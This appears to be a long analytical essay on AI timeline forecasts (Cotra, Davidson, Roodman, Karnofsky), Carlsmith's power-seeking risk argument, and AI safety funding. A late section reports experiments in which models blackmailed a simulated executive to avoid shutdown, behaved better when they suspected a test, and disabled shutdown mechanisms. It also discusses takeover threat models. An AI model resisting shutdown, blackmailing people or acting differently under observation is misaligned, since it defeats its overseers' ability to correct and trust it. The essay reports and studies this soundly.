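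If the largest training run in 2020 used 10²³ FLOP and effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, then by a rough calculation the largest runs in 2026 used the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is more than the median for the lifetime anchor, and nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed, so Cotra's low weight on that anchor looks sensible. At the same rate, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon median around 2028 and the medium-horizon median around 2031.

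These dates should not be taken as a new forecast, because spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Cotra's caution about algorithms also remains partly justified, because Epoch measured how much less compute it took to reach abilities models already had, and the same improvements may help less with abilities no model has yet.

Even so, the errors people have found so far mostly made her dates too late. Alexander says that the 2050s are no longer plausible as a central estimate, and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This makes Karnofsky's 2016 figure of at least 10% by 2036 look cautious. But it can't show that he had good grounds for the figure in 2016, since nobody had measured these rates for large models then.

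Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research, including the practical work, by the end of the year. The blog also published estimates of 5% for an AI that outperforms the best human experts and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control in the same period.

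By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that other forecasters had told her the 10% chance she gave to automated research seemed a bit high, but that it now felt about right to her. She still thought full automation was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026, because AI systems seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. But she no longer saw any solid trend that could rule it out in the near term.

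## 2020 and 2021: forecasts from base rates and economic history, and the 2021 summary

Cotra's forecast depended on comparing AI systems with brains. Her colleagues Tom Davidson and David Roodman used evidence that requires almost no knowledge of how AI works. Davidson asked how likely a field is to succeed in the next 16 years after failing for 64. He and Roodman also asked whether economic history gives any reason to rule out a change as large as transformative AI. In 2021 Karnofsky used their results and Cotra's to defend his own forecast.

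### Each year of research as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing the field used, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a human doing the same work. He asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI being built by 2036. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate.

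He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for an observer who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's answer is (N + 1) / (N + 2), as if the observer had also seen one earlier sunrise and one earlier failure. If each year of AI research is a trial, 64 years without success give a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance by 2036.

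But the same rule gives a 50% chance that the field would build AGI in its first year, and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those figures in 1956. Davidson therefore used a more general formula:

Chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying, and n is the number of failures so far. The remaining number, v, sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson called it the number of "virtual successes" and usually set it to 1. His preferred first-trial probability was 1/300, which with v = 1 means an even chance of success within 299 years. The forecast then works like this:

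1. In the first year of research, the chance of AGI is 1/300.
2. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364.
3. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance for 2036, if every earlier year fails, is 1/379.
4. The chance that all 16 years fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, which is 95.8%.
5. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4.2%.

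The 64 years of failure made little difference. If the chance had stayed at 1/300 a year, the result would have been about 5.2%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised that it hasn't arrived after 64 years. This is a good answer to people who think decades of failure show that AGI is far away. It also means that the forecast depends mostly on how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it.

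### How hard AGI looked at the start

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four classes of comparable cases.

| Comparison class | What Davidson took from it | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | He assumed ten, and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 |
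| Developments that transformed work and society | He assumed two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures is solved each year | About 1/170 |

The mathematical conjectures had the best data but resembled AGI least. Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant, but its 11 examples were all successes, so he lowered his cautious estimate. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

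A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's framework, called the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial" to which one could assign a sensible probability. Davidson did not claim that research is literally a series of separate trials, and a reader who dislikes that model can instead ask how likely AGI seemed within the first century of effort. Someone who would have said 25% in 1956 gets the same 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, whatever they think about the first year. The commenter still has a point, because few people could give a reason for choosing 25% over 5%.

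Davidson also considered the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since the earliest societies, so the count of failures should start around 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Because technology changed very slowly for most of that time, he also tried weighting each year by estimated technological progress. The years before 1956 then added only 139 trials, and the chance was 3.1%.

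### From 4% to 8%

Counting each calendar year as one trial treats a year with a few dozen researchers the same as a year with many thousands. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total work AI researchers had ever done. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with a typical 4.3% for American research, which raised the chance by 2036 to about 8%. The other was a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run, which raised the chance to about 15%.

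For his central forecast, he gave each of the three definitions a starting weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then adjusted these weights to reflect that no one had built AGI by 2020, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%.

The computing version relied on Cotra's model. It used her figures for the price of computing and gave most of its weight to two calculations that used the lifetime and evolution anchors to estimate how much computing AGI might need. Those calculations also relied on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. By a rough calculation, leaving out the computing version would reduce Davidson's 8% to about 5%.

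Davidson also calculated that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. But he had assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $1 billion, and spending seems to have come close to that about ten years early. Under his framework, the extra computing would count as extra trials. He had not tested the framework on earlier technologies, though he said he would like to try it on things that people in 1920 expected to be important.

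### Whether the economy can grow that fast

Transformative AI would probably make the world economy grow much faster. Open Philanthropy notes in its guide to its staff's writing that the economies of the richest countries have grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Such steady growth makes forecasts of a sudden jump look suspicious.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) looked at a much longer period, over which growth has mostly accelerated. For most of history, a larger economy supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better technology made the economy larger. In a simplified version of this loop, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If an economy starts at 3% growth, its first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after about 4. Growth reaches 30% a year after 30 years, and after 33 years the formula gives an infinite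 economy. A real economy can't do that, so the trend must break before then, but it can still produce a period of extremely fast growth.

Karnofsky wrote in his August 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI* that Roodman's projection implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman warned that his model could not fully accommodate a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. He wanted people to read the projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

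In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson examined how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At that rate, the economy would double in under three years. He weighed the long history of accelerating growth against two centuries of stable growth, and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. He also thought economic considerations gave no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century.

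Critics can object to the growth argument in several ways:

- **Growth should already be speeding up.** If AI were about to transform the economy, it should be adding enough value to show up in the growth of the most developed countries, where growth has been stagnating. Karnofsky thought this was reasonable, and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. His reply was that the last 200 years might be a "blip" in a longer acceleration. That is possible, but those 200 years are also the part of the record with the best data.
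- **The past may be a few jumps.** Economists still disagree about whether the data show one continuous acceleration or several very different periods, each with faster growth than the last. If there were only a few jumps, fitting a smooth curve to them says little about the date of the next one. Another jump could still happen.
- **People are having fewer children.** The old loop depended on wealth producing more people, but rising wealth now tends to lower birth rates. Roodman accepted that this could delay the acceleration for decades unless machines replaced workers.
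- **Some work may resist automation.** If people had to do a tenth of all work at their present speed, making the rest instantaneous could raise output at most tenfold. Explosive growth might then be brief or never begin. AGI in Davidson's sense could do nearly all cognitive work, so this objection is strongest against less capable systems and against physical work that robots cannot do.

Even with falling birth rates, AI that could replace workers would let a larger economy produce more labour again, so it would be a good explanation of how the old acceleration could resume. But Roodman projected total output without using any information about AI research, so his dates would be much the same if AI researchers had made no progress for decades. His projection therefore weakens the objection that the world never changes so quickly, but it gives hardly any evidence about whether or when AI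 will cause such a change.

### How much proof an extraordinary claim needs

Karnofsky wrote his August essay for people who found transformative AI this century too wild to believe. He suggested that people usually react this way because a simple way of looking at a claim makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder's claim that a startup will become Google seems very unlikely because most startups do not. He then tried to express the skepticism about his own claim as starting probabilities.

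His essay claimed a 15% to 30% chance that this was the most important century in one sense or another. He put the chance of transformative AI this century at about two-thirds. If it arrived, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least an even chance that whatever replaced them would be able to build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three gives about 17%. In 2014 he had warned against letting a chain of uncertain guesses like this one settle a decision.

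Only one century can be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky answered that if the future is that long, people alive now are among the earliest humans, and the earliest centuries may matter more than the rest. If there is a 10% chance that a stable galactic civilisation will begin within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it starts. He admitted that this was still about 100 times lower than his own figure. To justify his higher figure, he pointed to other signs that the present is unusual, such as an economy that has grown more in the last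 two centuries than in all earlier history combined. He did not put a number on how much these signs should count.

A sceptic could accept all of these signs and still doubt that this is the most important century, because later centuries might bring changes just as large. The weaker claim that this century could bring transformative AI was enough for Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision.

Karnofsky also used Davidson's forecast as a starting point, describing its probabilities as lower than his own "but not much lower". This was fair for 2036, where Davidson's 8% was close to Karnofsky's "more than 10%", but less fair for later dates. Moving from Davidson's 13% by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% requires evidence about seven times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Moving from 20% by 2100 to two-thirds requires evidence eight times as likely. Part of the gap may come from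 the definitions, because Davidson's AGI is harder to build than transformative AI, but the rest has to come from evidence about AI itself.

### Karnofsky's list of methods

In September 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gathered the methods into one table and stated his own conclusion. He was mainly interested in systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The table below gives his summary of each method and the event it concerned.

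| Method | Event | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | Somebody can afford to train a transformative model | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Long-run economic history (Roodman) | Explosive growth | No probability; projected for 2043 to 2065 | | |
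| Economic theory and history (Davidson) | Growth above 30% a year | No probability; no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century | | |
| Chance that any one century is the most important | The most important century | No probability for AI; this century already looks special | | |
| Record of past AI forecasts (Muehlhauser) | Human-level AI | No probability; people often exaggerate the early hype | | |
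| **Karnofsky's own conclusion** | **Transformative AI** | **More than 10%** | **About 50%** | **About two-thirds** |

Only the first three methods produce probabilities for AI, and they agree best about 2036. For 2060, the survey and the biological anchors both give about 50%, while Davidson's method gives 13%. Karnofsky's conclusion follows the two higher figures, which is reasonable because Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI researchers were to their goal. But the case for 50% by 2060 then rests on two methods, and Karnofsky noted that AI researchers gave much later dates when asked a slightly different version of the survey question.

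The four remaining rows answer objections, such as that transformative AI is impossible this century because economies never grow that fast or because AI researchers have always exaggerated. They give people who held that view good reason to reconsider, but someone who already thought transformative AI possible, though unlikely, could accept all four rows and keep the same estimate.

The methods also concern different events. Karnofsky acknowledged this, but argued that the systems in all the forecasts were at least as capable as the ones he cared about, so the forecast probabilities should if anything be too low. This argument holds for the survey and for Davidson's AGI. Explosive growth is different, because it would be a possible later result of transformative AI, and something other than AI could in principle cause it.

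### Shared inputs

Several rows depended on one another. Cotra's figures went into Davidson's forecast, so if she was wrong about the price of computing, both forecasts would be wrong in the same direction. Davidson's growth report discussed Roodman's model at length, so the two growth rows are largely two interpretations of the same history. Karnofsky's answer to the objection about the most important century also relied partly on Davidson's point about how recently AI research began.

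The same people were also involved. Davidson credited Nick Beckstead with prompting the work on priors and guiding it throughout, and thanked Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith, Muehlhauser and Roodman for comments. Comments from colleagues usually improve a report, but they also make its author less likely to reach a conclusion those colleagues would find strange.

The list did not include the advisors' judgement, which had carried the most weight in 2016. Karnofsky now argued against relying exclusively on AI researchers for such forecasts. He compared this to asking solar energy or oil companies to predict climate change, since they know part of the subject but do not specialise in forecasting. His own figure for 2036 hardly changed, going from at least 10% within 20 years to more than 10% within 15. If the chance were the same every year, this would imply a yearly chance about a third higher.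 But both figures were minimums, so they do not show whether his actual estimate had moved.

### The reviewers and the missing experts

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review most of the reports. Karnofsky wrote that machine learning researchers had reviewed the biological anchors report, economists had reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, and academics who study probability and uncertainty had reviewed his report on priors. For Carlsmith's report on the brain, the staff published notes from more than 20 conversations with experts. Nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's model or Muehlhauser's history of past forecasts, though the economists saw much of Roodman's analysis in the report on explosive growth.

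Some reviewers disagreed significantly, and Open Philanthropy published Davidson's exchanges with sceptical economists alongside his growth report. Karnofsky thought none of the disagreements showed that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticising mathematical papers whose key assumptions are scattered and hard to find. This is a real problem in Davidson's framework, where the most important input depends on judgements about four loosely comparable classes.

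*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a group's entry in a contest for critical reviews, also examined Karnofsky's summary. It concluded that his probabilities seemed reasonable given the reports, and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. This supports his inference from the reports but leaves open whether the reports were right.

Karnofsky recalled that several years before the reports, he and some colleagues had suspected that this might be the most important century, but their arguments were vague and "mostly or perhaps entirely picked up from other people". For many of the facts, they relied on the impressions of people who had thought a lot about the subject. When they tried the arguments on AI researchers and economists, they could not state them clearly enough for anyone to refute. They wrote the reports partly to give critics something definite to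 challenge. Afterwards he believed the hypothesis more strongly.

The reports were thus a serious test, but the people who ran it had already found the arguments persuasive, and they also chose the questions and commissioned the reviews. This kind of test is better at catching errors in a calculation than at revealing a method that nobody in the group thought to try.

Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular". No academic field studied when transformative AI would arrive, and he conceded that no expert consensus supported even a 10% chance by 2036. He still thought people should act before such a field existed, because waiting could take decades. He compared the situation to the early weeks of a pandemic, when evidence of danger is available but institutions are not used to acting on it. He also hoped that publicising the hypothesis would attract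 experts who could refute it. Anyone who always waited for a consensus, he thought, would never be early to notice an important problem, so it was "OK to be at some risk of self-delusion and insularity".

Karnofsky's argument about waiting is persuasive for a small bet like the one Open Philanthropy made in 2016. It is less persuasive for commitments of billions of dollars, because a group finds it harder to admit a mistake after committing that much. The hope of attracting critics was reasonable, but critics will respond only if they think a hypothesis is worth their time. In 2012 he had himself treated experts' silence as a reason to hold back, but by 2021 he was asking sceptics not to treat it that way.

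## 2021: Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI could seize power

A reader could accept every forecast in Karnofsky's 2021 summary and still expect transformative AI to do what people wanted. In 2016 Karnofsky had a rough impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but he gave no figure. In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* put the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, at about 5%. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power had also gone into Cotra's model.

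Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, which examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes. He shared the draft in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), where he described its conclusions as his own rough views, not the institution's.

### The six premises

Like Bostrom, Carlsmith started from the idea that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to gain power and keep it. He thought this made the danger different in kind from a nuclear accident, because radioactive contamination, though hard to clean up, does not try to defeat the people cleaning it up.

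Earlier writers had often compared humanity's future with the situation of chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith found the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people will decide a great deal about how they build AI.

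He therefore made a more detailed argument about one kind of system, which he called APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining or keeping power would achieve. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

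| Premise (by 2070) | What it claims | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
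| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines drew on Open Philanthropy's recent forecasting work, so an error in those forecasts would carry over into the 5%. Carlsmith was torn about how hard alignment would be. Developers choose systems by how they behave on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. But he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless a system actively hides them. He expected smaller failures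 to serve as warnings before any failure that did $1 trillion of damage, though he doubted that the least cautious developers would heed them. He also saw a very large gap between damage on that scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power.

Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

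In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, without giving reasons or new probabilities for the premises. In an earlier discussion with Nate Soares, who led MIRI, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed (Soares, 2021, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). That change alone would have had to raise the premise's probability from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10%.

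The report also supplied the second discount missing from the 2016 case, for the chance that transformative AI arrives and goes well. Carlsmith's original figures imply about an 8% chance of this kind of catastrophe if people can build APS systems by 2070. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of transformative AI estimated in 2016 gives 0.8%. AI would then have outranked a policy cause only if its stakes were about 125 times as large. The comparison is rough because APS systems are not the same as transformative AI and the 8% leaves out misuse.

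### A chain of premises in an organisation that preferred clusters

Carlsmith's report multiplies six best guesses, so it closely fits Karnofsky's description of sequence thinking. But Karnofsky's 2014 rule allowed sequence thinking for exploring an idea, as Carlsmith was doing. Carlsmith left open what anyone should do about the risk, and Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority five years earlier.

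Carlsmith also had doubts of the kind a cluster thinker would raise. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong. The people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, most of whom were in that circle because they already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts, "hazily", within the probabilities themselves, so nobody can tell how much they lowered the 5% estimate. A cluster thinker would have kept them separate and used them to limit how far the whole calculation could move a decision.

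In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the Singularity Institute's scenario joined too many assumptions. Carlsmith's argument uses less extreme ones and does not require a sudden jump in ability, one system that dominates the world, or an AI with an explicit utility function. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that the incentives premise is false, for example because collections of specialised programs handle most tasks. This allows for Karnofsky's earlier idea that advanced AI might work as a tool.

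Carlsmith's multiplication partly supports Karnofsky's complaint, since five uncertain steps reduced a 65% chance of APS systems to a 5% chance of catastrophe. But 5% is far above the tiny probabilities that Karnofsky associated with Pascal's mugging. Writing the steps down also let other people dispute them one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises.

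### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities. It told them that staff would normally pass their answers on to Carlsmith so he could improve the next version (instructions at the top of Aschenbrenner 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*). Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews and probabilities. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate and later developed his main objection in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

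| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | A main point |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Wanted a positive argument that systems will seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Thought the argument neglected links with human misuse |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Thought developers might easily select systems that don't seek power |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Thought people could correct failures, with help from other AI |
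| David Wallace | 2% | Gave only a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expected warnings to prevent large failures |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Was more hopeful about avoiding large failures |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Wanted more on the biases of people deploying AI |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wanted more on the balance between aligned and misaligned AI |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Wanted the argument to ask what success would require |
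| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expected APS systems by about 2030 and a poor response |
| Soares | over 77% | Expected institutions to fail even if alignment was only fairly hard |

Seven of the twelve gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%, and six gave 2% or less. They were not a random sample, and one reader was surprised that the group lacked mainstream machine learning researchers. Garfinkel and Soares had also commented on earlier stages of the project. Despite these ties, Soares's estimate was almost 200 times Garfinkel's.

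Open Philanthropy later paid for a further test, run by the company Good Judgment, with 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. They were more worried than he was about the early steps. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, want to build them and find them hard to align, twice his 21%. But they were less worried about the later steps, giving 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe.

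Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view. Their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their records on questions decades away. He regarded the catastrophe premise as largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. But he acknowledged that higher numbers would have made him more confident, so to be consistent, he had to let lower ones make him less confident. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy still deserves credit for funding a test that could, and did, come out well below its own researcher's estimate.

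### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Soares argued that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was low partly because the argument had six steps. Someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain will put many of the steps near 50%, and six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.5%, while three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares suspected that it reflected the number of steps more than the facts about AI. He noticed the effect in his own estimates, which came to 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

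He also applied the method to survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Someone can therefore lower the estimate for either outcome by requiring several conditions to all hold for it.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. It is very unlikely, for example, that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, and leaving out the steps would hide why. He had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. That is a weak check, because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent. His better answer to Soares's survival argument was that humanity might survive without all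 three conditions, for example even if it had less than 20 years.

The other reviewers' answers suggest that the bias is real. Garfinkel's six probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, although they put the overall risk at 1%. Part of that fivefold gap may come from the arithmetic, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasts. The step-by-step method may therefore understate what its users believe, by several times in these cases, but an error of that size is too small to explain the gap between Garfinkel's and Soares's estimates.

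### Thorstad's objection, and premises that people read differently

Thorstad accepts that power would help nearly any agent get what it wants. But this is true of toddlers and toads as well as superhuman machines, and it doesn't imply that any of them will try to overthrow humanity. Carlsmith's argument needs the stronger claim that some AI systems will actually pursue power on that scale. Thorstad also examines mathematical theorems, chiefly by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that were meant to establish this stronger claim, and argues that they fail. In his review he put the probability of alignment difficulty at 0.1% and of disempowerment at 0.5%.

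This objection only partly applies to Carlsmith's argument. He never claimed that all agents seek power, and he gave less than even odds that building systems that avoid it would be much harder than building attractive but unsafe ones. He wrote that the answer would depend on how capable a system was, how long-term its goals were and how closely people monitored it. Unlike a toad, an APS system by definition understands what power would bring it. If it chooses plans by how well they serve its goals, it will seek power whenever the likely benefits outweigh the likely drawbacks. But nobody in 2021 knew how often trained systems would reason this way, or how often the benefits would be large enough. Thorstad was right that this step needed its own evidence, but his 0.1% estimate also needed strong evidence, because it implies that safe systems are nearly certain.

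Several reviewers also found the terms unclear. One superforecaster, an AI expert, gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets. He had admitted that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market. If one person gives a premise 40% and another gives it 80%, they may therefore disagree about AI or may only be interpreting the premise differently.

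### Changing one premise

The superforecasters and Carlsmith differed most proportionally over disempowerment. The next table replaces only that probability and keeps the rest of Carlsmith's original estimates.

| Source of the disempowerment figure | Disempowerment | Resulting risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters | 5% | 0.6% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 2.6% |
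| Carlsmith | 40% | 5.1% |
| Lifland | 80% | 10.3% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 12.2% |

One contested judgement can change the result by a factor of about 200. A single sceptical answer can make the risk very small, but even certainty about disempowerment raises it only to 12.8%. Reaching an estimate as high as Kokotajlo's requires pessimism at nearly every step.

Aschenbrenner's figure was lower because he expected competition to keep a misaligned AI in check, as it does China. He described China as having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and probably a desire for power. Soares thought that AI systems would pass quickly from being unable to do great harm to being able to kill everyone, leaving competitors little time to react. Most of the difference between a 20% and a 95% answer comes from this disagreement about speed, which Carlsmith's six premises do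 not address directly.

### Evidence from how models behave

Customer demand has led companies to build and sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, which is good evidence for the incentives premise. Setting that premise's probability to 100% raises the product of Carlsmith's original six probabilities from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Experiments with these models also bear on Thorstad's objection. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies harmless business goals and access to email in simulated firms. In one test, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research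 gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the models finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it.

In both experiments, models acted on an incentive to resist people, which is the step Thorstad said was missing. But Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and those goals came from the instructions. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that pursue unintended goals across many situations, often over long periods. A model trying to finish its assigned task is weaker evidence for that.

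Anthropic also ran a version of the blackmail test that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This bears on alignment difficulty because Carlsmith had relied on ordinary testing to catch many problems before deployment, and testing catches fewer if models behave better when they suspect a test. Someone who raised his 40% estimate for alignment difficulty to the superforecasters' 58% for this reason would get an overall risk of 7.4%. Neither experiment is much evidence about disempowerment, because blackmailing one simulated executive takes far less ability than defeating everyone who would try to stop a system from taking power.

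## 2022 to 2026: capability trends, expert surveys and spending

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million to reduce risks from AI. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety. New evidence about AI explains part of the increase. The rest came from changes in how much money the funder had, how many good projects it could find and how much other donors were giving.

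### Spending by year

Karnofsky and Berger (2022), in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, reported more than $400 million in grants for all causes and planned to roughly double that in 2022 and triple it by 2025. A fall in the stock market then cut the value of the funder's assets almost in half. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported that giving had still grown to more than $650 million. Alexander Berger, by then co-chief executive with Karnofsky, was the analyst who had ranked AI third among global catastrophic risks in 2014.

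| Year | Total giving | AI risk | AI share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | over $100 million | about $11 million | about 10% |
| 2021 | over $400 million | no separate figure | |
| 2022 | over $650 million | no separate figure | |
| 2023 | over $750 million | no separate figure | |
| 2024 | about $670 million | $168 million | about 25% |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | $351 million | about a third |
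| 2026 | no figure yet | on track for over $1 billion | |

The 2024 total is an estimate, worked back from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Berger wrote that giving had risen by over 50% to more than $1 billion. For years without a figure for AI, only figures for broader categories are available. About 30% of Open Philanthropy's giving through 2022 went to its longtermist causes, which included AI, pandemics and support for the people working on both. Grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022.

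The AI figures from 2024 on come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding, which mostly means training and supporting people who want to work on the risks. The list does not include AI policy, so the figures may leave out some grants. They also count money when Coefficient Giving promises it. More than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to use even misaligned AI systems safely, will last two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI will last three. Yearly spending is therefore growing more slowly than the table suggests.

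In spring 2025 Open Philanthropy's programme page listed more than 310 AI grants from its grants database, worth over $450 million in total. That is less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But fieldbuilding had its own programme, and Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

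### More money and more to spend it on

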